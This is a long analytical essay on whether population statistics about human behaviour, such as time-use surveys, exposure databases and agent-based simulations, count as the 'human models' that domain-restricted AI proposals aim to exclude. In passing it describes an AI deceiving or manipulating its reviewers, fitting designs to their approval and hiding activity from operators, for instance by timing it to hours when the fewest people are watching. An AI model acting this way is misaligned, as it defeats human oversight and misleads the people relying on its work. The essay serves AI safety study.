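# Do Population Statistics of Behavior Count as Models of Human Minds? A Question for AI Restriction Proposals

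## What the restriction proposals would withhold

Some AI safety researchers propose building powerful AI systems that do science and engineering while learning as little as possible about human minds. They reason that a system needs some understanding of how people think before it can manipulate or deceive them, and that many valuable tasks, such as predicting how proteins fold, don't require that understanding. Such a system is a domain-restricted AI, meaning that its developers limit which subjects it learns about.

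The restriction causes problems when the engineering serves people. An AI that designs ventilation needs data on how much time people spend indoors (close to 90% in the large American survey behind the usual figure), because the harm a pollutant does depends on how long people breathe it. That figure is a fact about human behavior, but the proposals differ on whether having it gives the system a human model in the sense they mean to exclude, and some are inconsistent on the point.

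In the widest sense, a human model is anything inside an AI system that represents how people think, choose or act. The indoor-time figure is an aggregate statistic, which describes a group and no particular person in it. Statisticians compute such figures from microdata, the records of single persons or single days. Theory of mind is much richer. It is the ability to understand what others do through their beliefs, desires and knowledge. The weaker form, associative theory of mind, consists of learned links between cues and actions, with no mental states among the causes. Someone who has noticed that umbrellas go with dark clouds can predict umbrellas this way. The stronger form, causal theory of mind, treats mental states as causes. Someone who has it understands that people carry umbrellas because they believe it will rain, and so can predict that a false forecast would lead people to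 carry them just as dark clouds do.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses people's judgment or exploits its weaknesses. It often involves deception, which means intentionally causing a false belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates the process of manipulation from its outcome. Propensity measures how far a model resorts to manipulative behavior, and efficacy measures how far that behavior changes people's beliefs and actions. The restriction proposals mainly affect efficacy, because a system with no knowledge of people might still try to manipulate them but would probably be bad at it.

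### Models of approval and models of behavior

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued the case at length in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Ramana Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. They were responding to a common approach in their field, which was to design systems that learn human values from what people say, do and approve of, because those values are hard to write down. They called whatever a system learns this way a human model, and extended the term to models of "other aspects of human cognition or behaviour", which, read literally, includes a statistic on how people spend their time.

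A few lines later, the paper uses the term "human models" more narrowly. It distinguishes what people actually want, on reflection, from procedures that stand in for it, such as approval, or what looks good to someone short of time and information. It counts human models among these procedures, and gives the example of a machine-learning model that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. The share of the day that people spend indoors fits this description poorly. It may reflect what people like, but it also reflects winter weather, office hours and where people sleep, and it doesn't record anyone's judgment of an outcome.

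Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. Suppose developers want an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to work across most domains) to design the mass transit system of a new city. They first run it in isolation on data from a fake city, then on data from stranger fake cities. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the developers should go ahead depends a great deal on whether the system models humans. If it doesn't, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good, but a system that models humans may have fitted the design to the reviewers' taste, and the reviewers have only their own judgment to check it with.

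Some invented numbers make the point concrete. Let one candidate design in ten be good, and let reviewers pass 90 percent of the good designs and 10 percent of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a design which passes is good comes to

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

If the system has learned the reviewers' habits well enough that half of its bad designs pass, the same calculation gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or about 0.17. In both cases the reviewers see a design that satisfies them.

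Kumar and Garrabrant put the loss in terms of mutual information, a measure, in bits, of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For two quantities X and Y,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Two unrelated coin tosses share zero bits; a coin toss and an honest report of it share one. When a system models humans, its outputs share more information with human judgment, and human judgment becomes a less independent check. Some of this overlap is innocent, since a competent designer and a competent reviewer both respond to quality. The worrying part is the overlap that remains once one knows how good the design really is. The indoor-time figure adds next to nothing there. It helps the system produce better ventilation, which in the numbers above would raise the one in ten, and it has no bearing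 on how an engineer reads a report.

Leaving out human models weakens the problem without removing it, as Kumar and Garrabrant admit. Developers who reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again are still selecting for whatever gets past them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this outer loop to exert less pressure than a search inside the system that aims at approval from the start, because the outer loop repeats less often. They compare the inner search to a student who prepares by studying past tests. The student's score rises but becomes an increasingly poor measure of how well the student knows the material.

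Their post discusses manipulation as part of the risk from bugs. A system's behavior depends on its knowledge, and an error in building it will change that dependence in unplanned ways, so they argue that it is better if the knowledge has little to do with what people want. Accidentally reversing the sign of a puzzle-solving objective would do less harm than reversing the sign of an objective about human preferences. They write that "a good psychological model of humans" makes it much easier for a system to hack into supposedly secure systems, hide its activity from its operators and manipulate them, because it can infer what mistakes people might make, what loopholes they might overlook and how they might respond to its actions. They also hold that a system with accurate models of people is close "in design space" to one that uses those models against them.

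The passage most relevant to population statistics concerns fairly specific knowledge of people's mistakes, oversights and reactions. An average of time spent indoors includes none of these. Two other worries behind the proposals have even less to do with such averages, because both require something close to a simulation of a person. One is that a detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, and the other is that a system trained to predict agents might develop agents inside it.

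Yet according to the same post, a system probably cannot be kept entirely free of information about people. Even tasks that seem independent of people reveal a little about the motives behind them, a difficulty the post calls implicit human models. A transit system's specification already describes its passengers to some extent, because the system is built for them, and abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever composed them. This is hard to reconcile with another remark in the post, that if human modeling is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. Taken strictly, that remark would exclude even the information about passengers. Anyone who accepts instead that some human information will get in needs a way to tell which information that will be.

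### Whitelists and sandboxes

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an AI that may model minds, but in no more detail than some whitelisted class of models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" recalls the psychologists who described behavior without reference to mental states, and an average of hours spent indoors also describes behavior in this way.

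For humans, the whitelist requires that the permitted models clearly be too simple to be sapient, and that the AI have a reliable way to notice whenever it is modeling a human, "including modeling something else that was partially affected by humans". People affect indoor air by breathing it, warming it and opening windows, so the ventilation task would set off the detector, and the AI would then have to represent the occupants with a model from the list. As a possible exception, the article suggests that the AI might have a more sophisticated model of some of its programmers' intentions, provided the model stays too weak to manipulate them psychologically. This condition shows that the list is meant to prevent psychological manipulation, and a model of the hours people spend indoors is far too weak for that.

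Keeping such a list would be laborious. In one variant, human monitors identify each new subject and decide whether to admit it. According to Arbital, this would require a lot of sustained vigilance, especially if the AI tries to open a new human-modeling domain every second. Exposure science would produce a steady stream of requests to admit new subjects, one for each habit that affects what people breathe, touch or swallow.

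In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then at the same institute as Garrabrant, described STEM AI, a proposal to restrict a model by subject matter. Developers would train the model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect what goes on inside a model, to make sure it is not reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. Hubinger hopes such a model would be far less able to trick people than one with "complex models of human behavior".

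Hubinger's wording gives reasons both to withhold population data and to allow it. Hubinger wrote "behavior", where Kumar and Garrabrant had written "psychological", and time-use surveys record behavior. But the models Hubinger fears are complex, and a single percentage is not. The word "abstract" is harder to apply. Calculating airflow through a duct is an abstract engineering problem in a way that ventilating a nursing home is not, and Hubinger does not say whether facts about the residents belong inside the sandbox. The sandbox would also leave some risks in place. Hubinger expects that the best STEM AIs, in the limit, would have goals at odds with humans, and notes that a model that considers only what is in the sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it.

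By December 2022 the researcher davidad (David Dalrymple) had described a much stricter filter. In *Side-channels*, davidad argued that developers can keep an AI from learning any particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry if they meet two conditions. The program must run deterministically, with no clock, network or source of randomness that could let in information about the outside world. Its training inputs must also be as likely in our universe as in one where octopus minds made of organosilicon had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early and since superseded description of the atom. Games of Go that a program plays against itself pass easily. A Newtonian physics simulator filled with randomly shaped, semi-rigid objects is davidad's example of an input that trades some safety for usefulness in engineering.

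The indoor-time figure comes from a survey of Americans, not octopuses, so it fails the filter. So does almost everything else about ventilating a building for people, including how much air human lungs move. The filter withholds information about the human body as thoroughly as information about the human mind, and davidad intended that, since the list of things to keep out includes virology and biochemistry.

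*Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, a recent legislative proposal by law professor Martin Skladany, has the narrower target. Skladany wants lawmakers to ban research in behavioral economics and neuroscience from training data, a kind of rule he calls a datarail. The forbidden topics include framing effects (people answer differently when the same choice is worded differently), loss aversion, anchoring, present bias and herd behavior. The list does not include hours spent indoors, and Skladany would consider exceptions to it for medical and public health research in specific contexts.

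Skladany's list includes framing effects, which are aggregate statistics. An experimenter gives two groups different wordings and reports the difference between their averages, so the result doesn't describe any individual. Skladany would therefore withhold some population-level regularities and allow others, depending on their subject. Skladany also concedes that an AI might work out the same weaknesses on its own from how people communicate with each other.

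### Counting bits

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript of a conversation about how much human information is too much, between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who was more skeptical of the whole approach. By then Garrabrant had a clearer idea of what it meant to call modeling humans "close" to manipulating them. Garrabrant still thought a system might slip from modeling into manipulation, but now saw the main danger as an overseer being unable to tell the two apart when looking inside the system. Garrabrant guessed that with twenty years of real effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a model thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but saw no hope of distinguishing a model trying to manipulate its overseer from one reasoning about people for legitimate ends.

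Strict rules make oversight easier, whether or not any particular fact is harmful. An overseer can more easily search for any trace of human beings than decide whether each trace is innocent. Once developers allow the indoor-time figure, the ventilation system has a legitimate reason to contain information about people, and somebody must distinguish that information from the illegitimate kind. It is not obvious how much harder this makes the overseer's job. Telling an occupancy number from a plan to mislead an operator looks far easier than the distinction Garrabrant despaired of making, which was between two elaborate ways of thinking about the overseers themselves.

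Garrabrant pictured the system as a partly transparent box that has "mutual information with a bunch of stuff that humans do", and expected inspection to show little more than whether any such information is there. Shah preferred to speak of degrees, because yes-or-no terms lead people to say too many wrong things here, and proposed a scale of human modeling from 0 to 10. Shah thought a system's place on the scale depends mostly on the task its developers give it, and much less on the source of its training feedback. In a summary of the exchange, Shah listed physics and engineering among the tasks that require little human modeling, and sales and marketing among those that require a lot. Ventilation would presumably score low, but above zero.

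Bits are a poor measure of danger, as the indoor-time figure shows. A percentage rounded to a whole number has 101 possible values, so learning it conveys at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. Whether the engineer who approves the designs ever reads the appendices is a yes-or-no question, so learning the answer conveys at most one bit, but that bit would be more useful to anyone trying to get a bad design past the engineer. Garrabrant seems to have seen this problem. In the questions after the conversation, a participant objected that mutual information was too low a bar. Garrabrant replied that it was never meant as the metric for deciding whether a system models humans, and that it only shared an intuition with the right concept, which nobody had yet invented.

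### Four tests, one number

The proposals yield at least four tests, and they disagree about the ventilation system.

Under the strictest test, a system may have no information about humans at all. This is davidad's filter, and requiring zero mutual information with human affairs amounts to the same test. The indoor-time figure fails, but so do door heights and body temperature, which suggests that the test measures something other than the potential for manipulation. Its advantage is that developers can apply it to a dataset without a theory of what makes knowledge dangerous.

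A whitelist is more flexible, because its keepers decide what goes on it. The indoor-time figure should qualify by Arbital's standards, since a percentage is not sapient and gives an AI no leverage over its programmers. The keepers would have more trouble with an accumulation of such figures. Average hours indoors are harmless, and the same average broken down by age or by day of the week probably is too, but keepers who approve each table separately never have to judge the whole collection. One reader of Bensinger's transcript suggested a different limit, under which an agent could model human social cognition only up to the level of a five-year-old but could become arbitrarily skilled at physical tasks. That rule limits the depth of a model, so it would allow the indoor-time figure and all the other tables.

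Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning about manipulation supports testing whether a system has a psychological model from which it could infer people's errors and reactions. The figure here does not give the system such a model, because it records where people are, not what they believe, want or are likely to miss. Some related statistics are less clear-cut. Occupational health researchers also care how many workers take off an uncomfortable respirator, which is a rate of human error even if it describes no particular person.

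Hubinger's concern is the ability to trick people, which belongs to a whole system and cannot really be judged from a single fact. The indoor-time figure would not tell a system what lie to tell or whom to deceive. Finer data of the same kind might be of some use to a system trying to escape notice, however, because an hourly count of the people in a building shows when the fewest are watching, without any psychology. Kumar and Garrabrant list hiding activity from the operators alongside manipulation, so they had this risk in mind, though they trace it to psychological knowledge.

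Applying the same tests to a few other pieces of knowledge shows what moves the verdict.

| What the system knows | Any human information? | Whitelist | Psychological model? | Helps it trick people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of time spent indoors | Yes | Easy to admit | No | Hardly |
| Share of workers who remove a respirator in hot weather | Yes | Arguable | Borderline: a rate of error | A little, in combination |
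| Average effect of wording a choice as a loss | Yes | Banned by Skladany | Yes, a crude one | Yes |
| What one named reviewer tends to overlook | Yes | Too risky for Arbital | Yes | Yes |

The top three rows are all aggregate statistics but get different answers, so being an average does not determine the answer. It seems to depend on whether a system could learn from the regularity how people's choices or judgments respond to something the system could do to them.

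### Usefulness and oversight

Critics of the proposals mainly object that a system lacking knowledge of people would be of little use and that people could not properly supervise it.

Kumar and Garrabrant raise the first objection to their own position. People are the obvious source of information about which behavior is useful, and without it someone must specify each task precisely without referring to people. Such specifications are fragile and usually leave out something people care about. Shah made a similar point in the conversation, saying that if "modeling humans" is read broadly enough, there is always an incentive to do it, because an AI needs some information about people's preferences to do anything they like. In an unsigned comment beneath the Arbital article, the writer would find it shocking if people accepted so large a loss of efficacy for the sake of safety, and doubts that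 the restriction would add much safety anyway. The writer argues that if a system is safe only as long as it does not think about people, something is deeply wrong with it, and the fault will probably show up in another way.

The replies are that the remaining abilities would still be valuable. The Arbital article holds that an AI that understood material objects and technology extremely well could still change the world's situation, even if it understood no minds. Hubinger mentions protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses, and says the economic gains might exceed those from any other advanced AI. Despite these gains, Hubinger adds, a STEM AI could not help to align later systems with humans, because its safety comes from not thinking about humans, and the technology it produces might make it easier for others to build dangerous AI.

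The force of the objection depends on which test the developers adopt. The ventilation system would lose little that it needs under a ban on psychological models, because it could still use occupancy figures, but it could not do its job under a ban on all human information. Hubinger's own examples differ in how much human information they require. Folding a protein takes no knowledge of how people live, but finding out whether a drug cures anyone means studying patients, including some who smoke or forget their pills. A restriction that covered population statistics would give up much of the benefit that defenders of restriction cite.

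The second objection is that people who supervise an AI's reasoning also teach it about themselves, so avoiding human models rules out human oversight of how a system thinks. Shah considers this the main counterargument, because such oversight could make the system a good deal safer. The two researchers agreed that feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, as when a simulation scores a ventilation design by the pollution left in each room. They also agreed that feedback on the process that produced the results will almost inevitably carry information about whoever gives it. Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system tenfold (a number Shah said was made up), but would add about one percent in a marketing system.

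Garrabrant answered that the two paths carry different risks. A system that learns to reason without human guidance may come to think in ways that nobody understands, while one that learns under close guidance also learns about the people guiding it. Garrabrant was not sure which was worse and wanted researchers to work on both, especially because few were working on the first. Shah thought the path without human models was much less likely to succeed, and doubted that its protection would last, because a system far more intelligent than people and seeking resources could quickly start learning about them. Garrabrant did not intend the restriction to be permanent either. A reader of the transcript asked why companies would accept such methods over whatever gives the best results fastest. Shah replied that both Shah and Garrabrant knew about those incentives, and imagined Garrabrant would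 say that every plan has some hard step.

By the argument about oversight, developers who withheld a population survey but kept reviewers' ratings would be withholding the less dangerous data. Ratings from a handful of reviewers teach a system how the people it would have to fool judge its work, while a survey of how thousands of strangers spend their day teaches it nothing about those reviewers' judgments.

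Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero would instead restrict a system's goals and the actions open to it. Under the proposal in their 2026 statement, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), the system would learn to predict everything, including human behavior, but members of the public could not ask it about the behavior of agents. Bengio argues, as Fortune (2026) reported, that a system with no goals of its own would be far less prone to manipulation and strategic deception. This safeguard limits the system's goals while leaving its knowledge of people almost untouched.

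## What exposure and epidemiological data record about people

The four tests gave conflicting results for a single percentage, and an AI that designs ventilation would need much more data than that. The term "population data" makes such data sound more uniform than it is. Exposure scientists, who study how much of a pollutant reaches people, publish data on behavior at very different levels of detail, from printed averages to computer simulations of a person's week minute by minute. Epidemiologists add figures that link behavior to disease, and public health researchers run experiments on how to change behavior.

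The table sorts the data into five levels. A level holds individuals if it contains records of single people, with or without their names.

| Level | Individuals | Sequences over time | Motives | Beliefs | Responses to interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summary tables | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Person-day diaries | Yes | Mostly within one day | Traces, in some activity codes | No | Rarely |
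| 3. Linked year-long histories | Composites of real people | Yes, assembled | The same traces | No | No |
| 4. Simulated people | Invented ones | Yes, generated | Simple needs | No | Only to changes in needs, schedules or surroundings |
| 5a. Risk coefficients | No | No | No | No | Of bodies, not of choices |
| 5b. Cohort records | Yes | Yes, real | If the questionnaire covers them | If the questionnaire covers them | Observed, with causes mixed together |
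| 5c. Behavior-change trials | In the underlying records | Often before and after | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |

### Level 1: summary tables

The indoor-time figure comes from a telephone survey that the US Environmental Protection Agency sponsored. From late September 1992 through September 1994, interviewers from the University of Maryland called households in the 48 contiguous states almost every day. They asked 9,386 people to recall 24 hours and give the start and end times of each combination of place and activity. According to *The National Human Activity Pattern Survey (NHAPS)* (2001), respondents spent an average of 87% of their time in enclosed buildings and about 6% in enclosed vehicles, leaving about an hour and 40 minutes a day for everywhere else. The proportions hardly varied between regions of the United States and Canada. Interviewers completed interviews in 63% of the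 households they contacted, so the averages leave out many people who could not or would not take part.

EPA gathers figures like these in its Exposure Factors Handbook, a reference for people who assess health risks. EPA's *About the Exposure Factors Handbook* lists tables of the minutes people spend in each room of the home, in vehicles, in the shower and near smokers. The chapter on activities still dates from 2011. Other chapters cover how much fish people eat and how often small children put their hands in their mouths. Some of these tables describe very few people. One gives outdoor mouthing rates by age for 38 children filmed by researchers, and another gives fish consumption by age for adults of the Squaxin Island Tribe. An average over a few children of the same age comes much closer to describing a child than a national average does.

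Sleep is a convenient behavior to follow through the levels because everyone does it. In *Longitudinal variability of time-location/activity patterns of population at different ages*, Wu, Bennett and colleagues (2011) collected online diaries from California families for up to 18 months. Parents of young children slept an average of 542 minutes a day (standard deviation 112), and on one day in ten they slept at least 675 minutes. Young children averaged 669 minutes. We can't tell from these figures why any parent slept as long as they did, or distinguish a parent who slept late on a Sunday from one who was ill.

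Summary tables often split a behavior into how many people do it and how much the "doers" do. Parents traveled on 86.5% of the diary days, averaging 89 minutes on those days, or 77 minutes over all days. An engineer can learn more from the split than from the combined average, but neither shows why anyone made a trip.

### Level 2: single days from real people

Averages are often too coarse for engineering. A designer who wants to protect the most exposed tenth of a population has to know how exposure varies, and *Exploring Global Exposure Factors Resources for Use in Consumer Exposure Assessments* recommends detailed activity databases over summary compendia for such probabilistic work. The main American database, EPA's *Consolidated Human Activity Database (CHAD)*, is free for anyone to download. It contains nearly 180,000 study days, each with details of the person such as age, sex, employment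 and education.

*The Consolidated Human Activity Database (CHAD) Documentation and Users' Guide* (Graham, Isaacs and colleagues, 2019) lists 179,250 diary days from 23 studies. About 69% of them come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' American Time Use Survey. CHAD has two files, one with a row for each diary day and the person who lived it, and another with a row for each event in that day. The events file records a night's sleep as a code for "Sleep or nap", a code for the bedroom, a start time and an end time. EPA splits events at every full hour to match them with hourly air-quality data, so sleep from midnight to seven takes up seven rows.

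The file on people includes many more details than the four that EPA's summary mentions. It has fields for race, occupation, household income, weight, pregnancy, smoking, asthma, and heart or lung disease, and some studies also provide county and zip code. Not every study fills in every field. The American Time Use Survey contributes no zip codes, while a study of children aged 2 to 12 contributes zip codes, race, and asthma. The file omits names, but that does not always hide people's identities. One North Carolina study followed 38 people in two counties, and a reader can learn from the user guide's coding notes that one of them restocked vending machines.

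CHAD has no field for what anyone believed or wanted. The code "Think and relax" records that someone spent time thinking, but not what they thought about. Some activity codes do include a purpose. "Walk for exercise" and "Walk for chores" are separate entries, distinguished by the walker's reason for walking. This is very limited information about motive, but a strict reader of the proposals would have to take it into account.

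The people who coded the diaries also relied on their own understanding of how people behave. Some participants in the North Carolina study filled the diary slots after their bedtime with their last activity of the evening, such as eating dinner. The coders kept the first of these entries and changed the rest to sleep. Training an AI on the finished file passes on the result of that judgment, but not the coders' reasoning about how tired people fill out tedious forms.

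These records describe individuals, so a rule that allowed only averages would exclude them. The newest diaries in the 2019 guide date from 2013, though, and old diaries from strangers are of little use for deceiving an AI's operators. A current collection in the same format that covered the operators themselves would be more worrying.

A single day's diary is also little evidence of a person's habits. Wu and colleagues reported in 2011 that 75% of CHAD's data were single-day diaries. If one of those diaries shows five hours of sleep, nobody can tell from it whether the person always sleeps that little or had a bad night.

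### Level 3: years assembled from different people's days

Many diseases develop over years of exposure, so exposure scientists need long histories, but few people will keep a diary for a year. EPA's Air Pollutants Exposure Model (APEX) therefore links diary days from different people. *Air Pollutants Exposure Model Documentation (APEX, Version 5.2) Volume II* (Glen, 2023) describes several ways to do this.

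In the simplest method, the program creates a person with a certain age, sex and employment status. For each date, it gathers diaries from days of the same type and similar temperature into a diary pool, then randomly draws one from someone who resembles the simulated person. With a typical setting, a simulated 30-year-old gets diaries from people aged 27 to 33 or, with lower probability, from people slightly younger or older. The program draws each day's diary independently of the previous draw.

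Building a simulated person's year from days drawn from different people's records produces good averages but unrealistic individual lives. Glen (2023), in *Air Pollutants Exposure Model Documentation (APEX, Version 5.2) Volume I*, explains that each simulated person becomes a composite of several real ones, so the simulated people are too similar to each other and each person's days vary too much. For example, a short sleeper's Monday might precede a long sleeper's Tuesday, and after 365 such draws nearly every simulated person has slept about the average amount for the year.

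Two statistics let the program correct this. The diversity statistic, D, measures how much of the variation in a behavior lies between people:

D = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²),

where σ_b² is the variance between people's long-term averages and σ_w² is the variance from day to day within the same person. If D is 0, everyone has the same average, and if D is close to 1, people differ from each other but hardly vary from one day to the next. The autocorrelation statistic, A, measures how much each day resembles the one before. It runs from −1 to +1 and is near zero when days follow each other at random.

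Wu and colleagues calculated a ratio of the same kind as D for sleep and found 0.24 for young children, 0.18 for their parents and 0.21 for older adults. The standard deviation of the children's sleep was 96 minutes, so the standard deviation is roughly 47 minutes (√0.24 × 96) between children's usual amounts of sleep and 84 minutes (√0.76 × 96) from day to day for one child. Ratios for other behaviors are similar. For 163 children in Southern California, Glen gives a D of 0.19 and an A of 0.22 for time outdoors, and 0.18 and 0.07 for travel. Isaacs, McCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical properties of longitudinal time-activity data for use in human exposure modeling*, followed eight working adults through four seasons and found D values and related ratios of about 0.08 to 0.26. An exception is time in an office, for which Wu and colleagues found a ratio of 0.74 on days when people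 went there.

To use D and A, the modeler picks one key variable, and the program ranks the diaries in each pool by it. EPA supplies files for time outdoors and time in vehicles, but a modeler could supply minutes of sleep. When all diaries have equal weight, a diary at rank R in a pool of K gets the score

x = (R − ½) / K,

so the 30th-shortest night among 200 scores 0.1475. The program gives each simulated person a target score, and the targets spread further apart as D rises. It draws a score for every day of the year from a distribution that peaks near the target, then puts the scores in an order that gives neighboring days about the right resemblance. Finally, it fills each date with the diary from that day's pool whose score is closest. Someone with a target of 0.75 tends to sleep longer than most of their peers, on weekdays and weekends alike, even though a different stranger may have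 lived each night.

Another method in APEX sorts the diaries into clusters by where people spent their time. It uses the people in CHAD who kept more than one diary to estimate how often one type of day follows another. In both methods, the program copies patterns without any account of their causes, which puts it close to the associative end of the scale, or below it. It leaves out even some simple links between actions, such as Glen's example of a smoker who opens a window, which changes how much outdoor air enters the home.

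Each of these histories describes a year that nobody lived, though an overseer who found one inside an AI might mistake it for a detailed biography because it accounts for every hour. The history is built from the diaries, the profile of the invented person, and little more than D and A, which are facts about how regular people's behavior is in general. It poses less of a threat to any real person than the shorter diaries that went into it.

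### Level 4: simulated people with needs

*Simulating exposure-related behaviors using agent-based models embedded with needs-based artificial intelligence* (Brandon, Dionisio and colleagues, 2018) describes the Agent-Based Model of Human Activity Patterns (ABMHAP), a program written at EPA that generates behavior instead of copying it. Each agent is a simulated person who follows rules taken from a technique in video-game programming. An agent has four needs, which are Rest, Hunger, Income and Travel. Each need has a satiation, n, from 0 (entirely unsatisfied) to 1 (entirely satisfied), and the agent acts on a need only when n is at or below a threshold, λ.

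For every simulated minute, the program goes through the same steps:

1. It checks whether the agent is free to choose. Sleeping, eating and commuting have to run to their end, and only lunch can interrupt work.
2. It looks for needs whose satiation is at or below λ.
3. For each of those needs, it checks which objects in the agent's surroundings could help. A bed at home serves Rest, and food serves Hunger. In the paper's terms, the objects "advertise" what they can do.
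4. It scores each available activity by how much urgency the activity would remove.
5. It starts the activity with the highest positive score. If there is none, the agent stays idle until the next minute.

The urgency of a need with satiation n is W(n) = 1/(n + ε) when n is at or below λ, and zero otherwise, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An activity's score is the urgency before it minus the urgency after it. Since completing an activity brings satiation back to 1, the urgency afterward is usually zero, so the activity that meets the least satiated need usually scores highest.

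Sleep at this level follows from the rule. In the published example, λ is 0.2, and agents on average wake at 8:00 and go to bed at 22:00. For an agent who wakes fully rested and normally keeps these times, Rest must fall from 1 to 0.2 in 14 hours, or about 0.057 an hour, and ten hours in bed restore it at 0.08 an hour. If dinner delays bedtime until 23:00, Rest falls to about 0.14, so the agent needs (1 − 0.143)/0.08, or 10.7 hours, of sleep and wakes at about 9:43.

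Brandon and colleagues simulated one working adult for just over a week and deliberately made the waking time erratic. On three workdays the agent woke so late that Hunger and Travel were both unsatisfied, and it left for work without breakfast. They had set Travel to drop much lower than Hunger to imitate people who rush when they are late. With invented values, a Hunger of 0.15 gives breakfast a score of about 6.7, and a Travel of 0.01 gives the commute a score of nearly 100. The agent also woke late on Saturday, but it had nowhere to go, so it ate.

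Whether a need of this sort counts as a mental state depends on how one defines a mental state. It functions like a desire in some ways. It is internal to the agent, grows more urgent with time, and competes with other needs, and changing it changes what the agent does. With the invented numbers above, raising Travel from 0.01 to 0.18 would lower the commute's score to about 5.6, and the agent would choose breakfast instead. In that respect, ABMHAP has more in common with a causal theory of mind than a year of linked diaries does.

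However, the needs are much less psychological than their names suggest. Income drops at the hour when work is due to begin. Hunger falls gradually, but the program first draws the time of the next meal from a distribution and then calculates how fast Hunger must fall to reach the threshold by then. Hunger therefore works as a timer for a meal already scheduled, whereas a person's hunger helps determine when they eat.

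ABMHAP does not represent beliefs. The food in the kitchen always advertises correctly, so an agent can never expect a meal that isn't there, and the program cannot represent a lie. In the umbrella example, ABMHAP could handle a wish to stay dry but not a false forecast. The program also leaves out other people. Brandon and colleagues excluded child rearing, family activities and unscheduled group activities, and consider the program suitable for working adults who live alone.

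Arbital's whitelist could easily admit ABMHAP, since four numbers and a timetable are clearly too simple to be sapient. A test for psychological models would also allow the present version if the program weren't so easy to expand, and I think it would be right to do so on most readings of "psychological".

Brandon and colleagues write that their framework can extend to any number of behaviors. If a programmer added a need for approval and let objects advertise more than they deliver, the agents would have something like social motives and false beliefs. The same five steps would then predict how to exploit them.

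### Level 5: coefficients, cohorts and trials

Epidemiologists connect behavior with illness through risk coefficients. Suppose that a fraction p of a population smokes and that smokers get a certain disease R times as often as other people. The share of cases that would not occur without smoking is then

p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1)).

If 20% of people smoke and R is 2, the share is 0.2/1.2, or one case in six. Putting a smaller p into the formula gives an estimate of how much disease would disappear if fewer people smoked. That estimate is about smoking's effects on the body, and it doesn't show how to persuade anyone to stop.

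Woodcock, Tatah and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Health Impact Assessment of Environmental Exposures Linked to Urban Transport*, draw a related distinction between assessing a vision for a city and assessing a policy. An assessor can calculate the health benefits of a city where many more people cycle without showing how the city would get there. To estimate the effect of a policy, the assessor needs evidence of how people respond to it, or a behavioral model. Woodcock and colleagues find that many assessments instead take the expected response from transport plans, which may have little evidence behind them. One of the frameworks they review counts attitudes, preferences and social norms among the influences on how people travel, so mental states enter the analysis when assessors try to explain what people will choose.

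Cohort records follow the same people over time, so they contain the real sequences that APEX has to assemble. In Wu and colleagues' small study of California families, for example, young children's sleep fell between 2007 and 2009, time in transit rose, and time at work and in shops fell. Wu and colleagues suggest that aging, gas prices and the recession may have played a part, but their diaries can't separate these causes. Many cohort studies also use questionnaires about mood, attitudes or beliefs about health, so their records describe mental states directly.

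Even CHAD includes some data that researchers collected to study how people respond to pollution. It has 2,907 diary days from children in 35 metropolitan areas, mostly from the summer of 2002, gathered to study whether children spend less time outdoors when ozone is high. Less time outdoors on those days would not by itself show that anyone was avoiding ozone, because ozone tends to build up on hot, sunny days, and heat can also drive children indoors.

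A trial removes this ambiguity. Researchers choose at random who gets a warning, pays a tax or sees a campaign, and compare the average behavior of the groups. The published result may be a single number that describes no individual and contains no information about beliefs, but it is interventional knowledge about people. If a trial found that air-quality warnings keep a certain share of children indoors, a system with that figure could estimate how many children a false warning would keep indoors, provided that parents trusted it as much as a true one.

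Engineers have legitimate uses for such results. Some ventilation systems work only if occupants replace the filters, and a designer choosing between a light, a text message and a small fine to prompt them would want to know which one people act on.

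## Mathematical limits on what averages reveal

An engineer usually can't determine from tables of how people ordinarily behave whether a warning light or a fine would work better. Several theorems explain why and set related limits on what averages reveal about people. But other theorems show that enough averages combined can reveal individual records, and that any system that can reliably steer people toward many different ends must contain a model of how they respond. All of these results rest on assumptions, some of which fail for the data that a domain-restricted AI would get.

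### From rates to people

Suppose that 70% of the workers at a plant are under 40 and that 60% of all its workers wear respirators. Let b be the share of under-40s who wear one, and c the share of older workers who do. The published figures give one equation with two unknowns:

0.7b + 0.3c = 0.6.

Since c must lie between 0 and 1, b must lie between (0.6 − 0.3)/0.7 and 0.6/0.7, or between 43% and 86%. The figures put no limit at all on the older workers, whose rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published the general rule in 1953. If a share X of a population belongs to a group and a share T shows some behavior, the group's own rate lies between

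max(0, (T − 1 + X)/X) and min(1, T/X).

The rule assumes only that both figures are correct and describe the same people.

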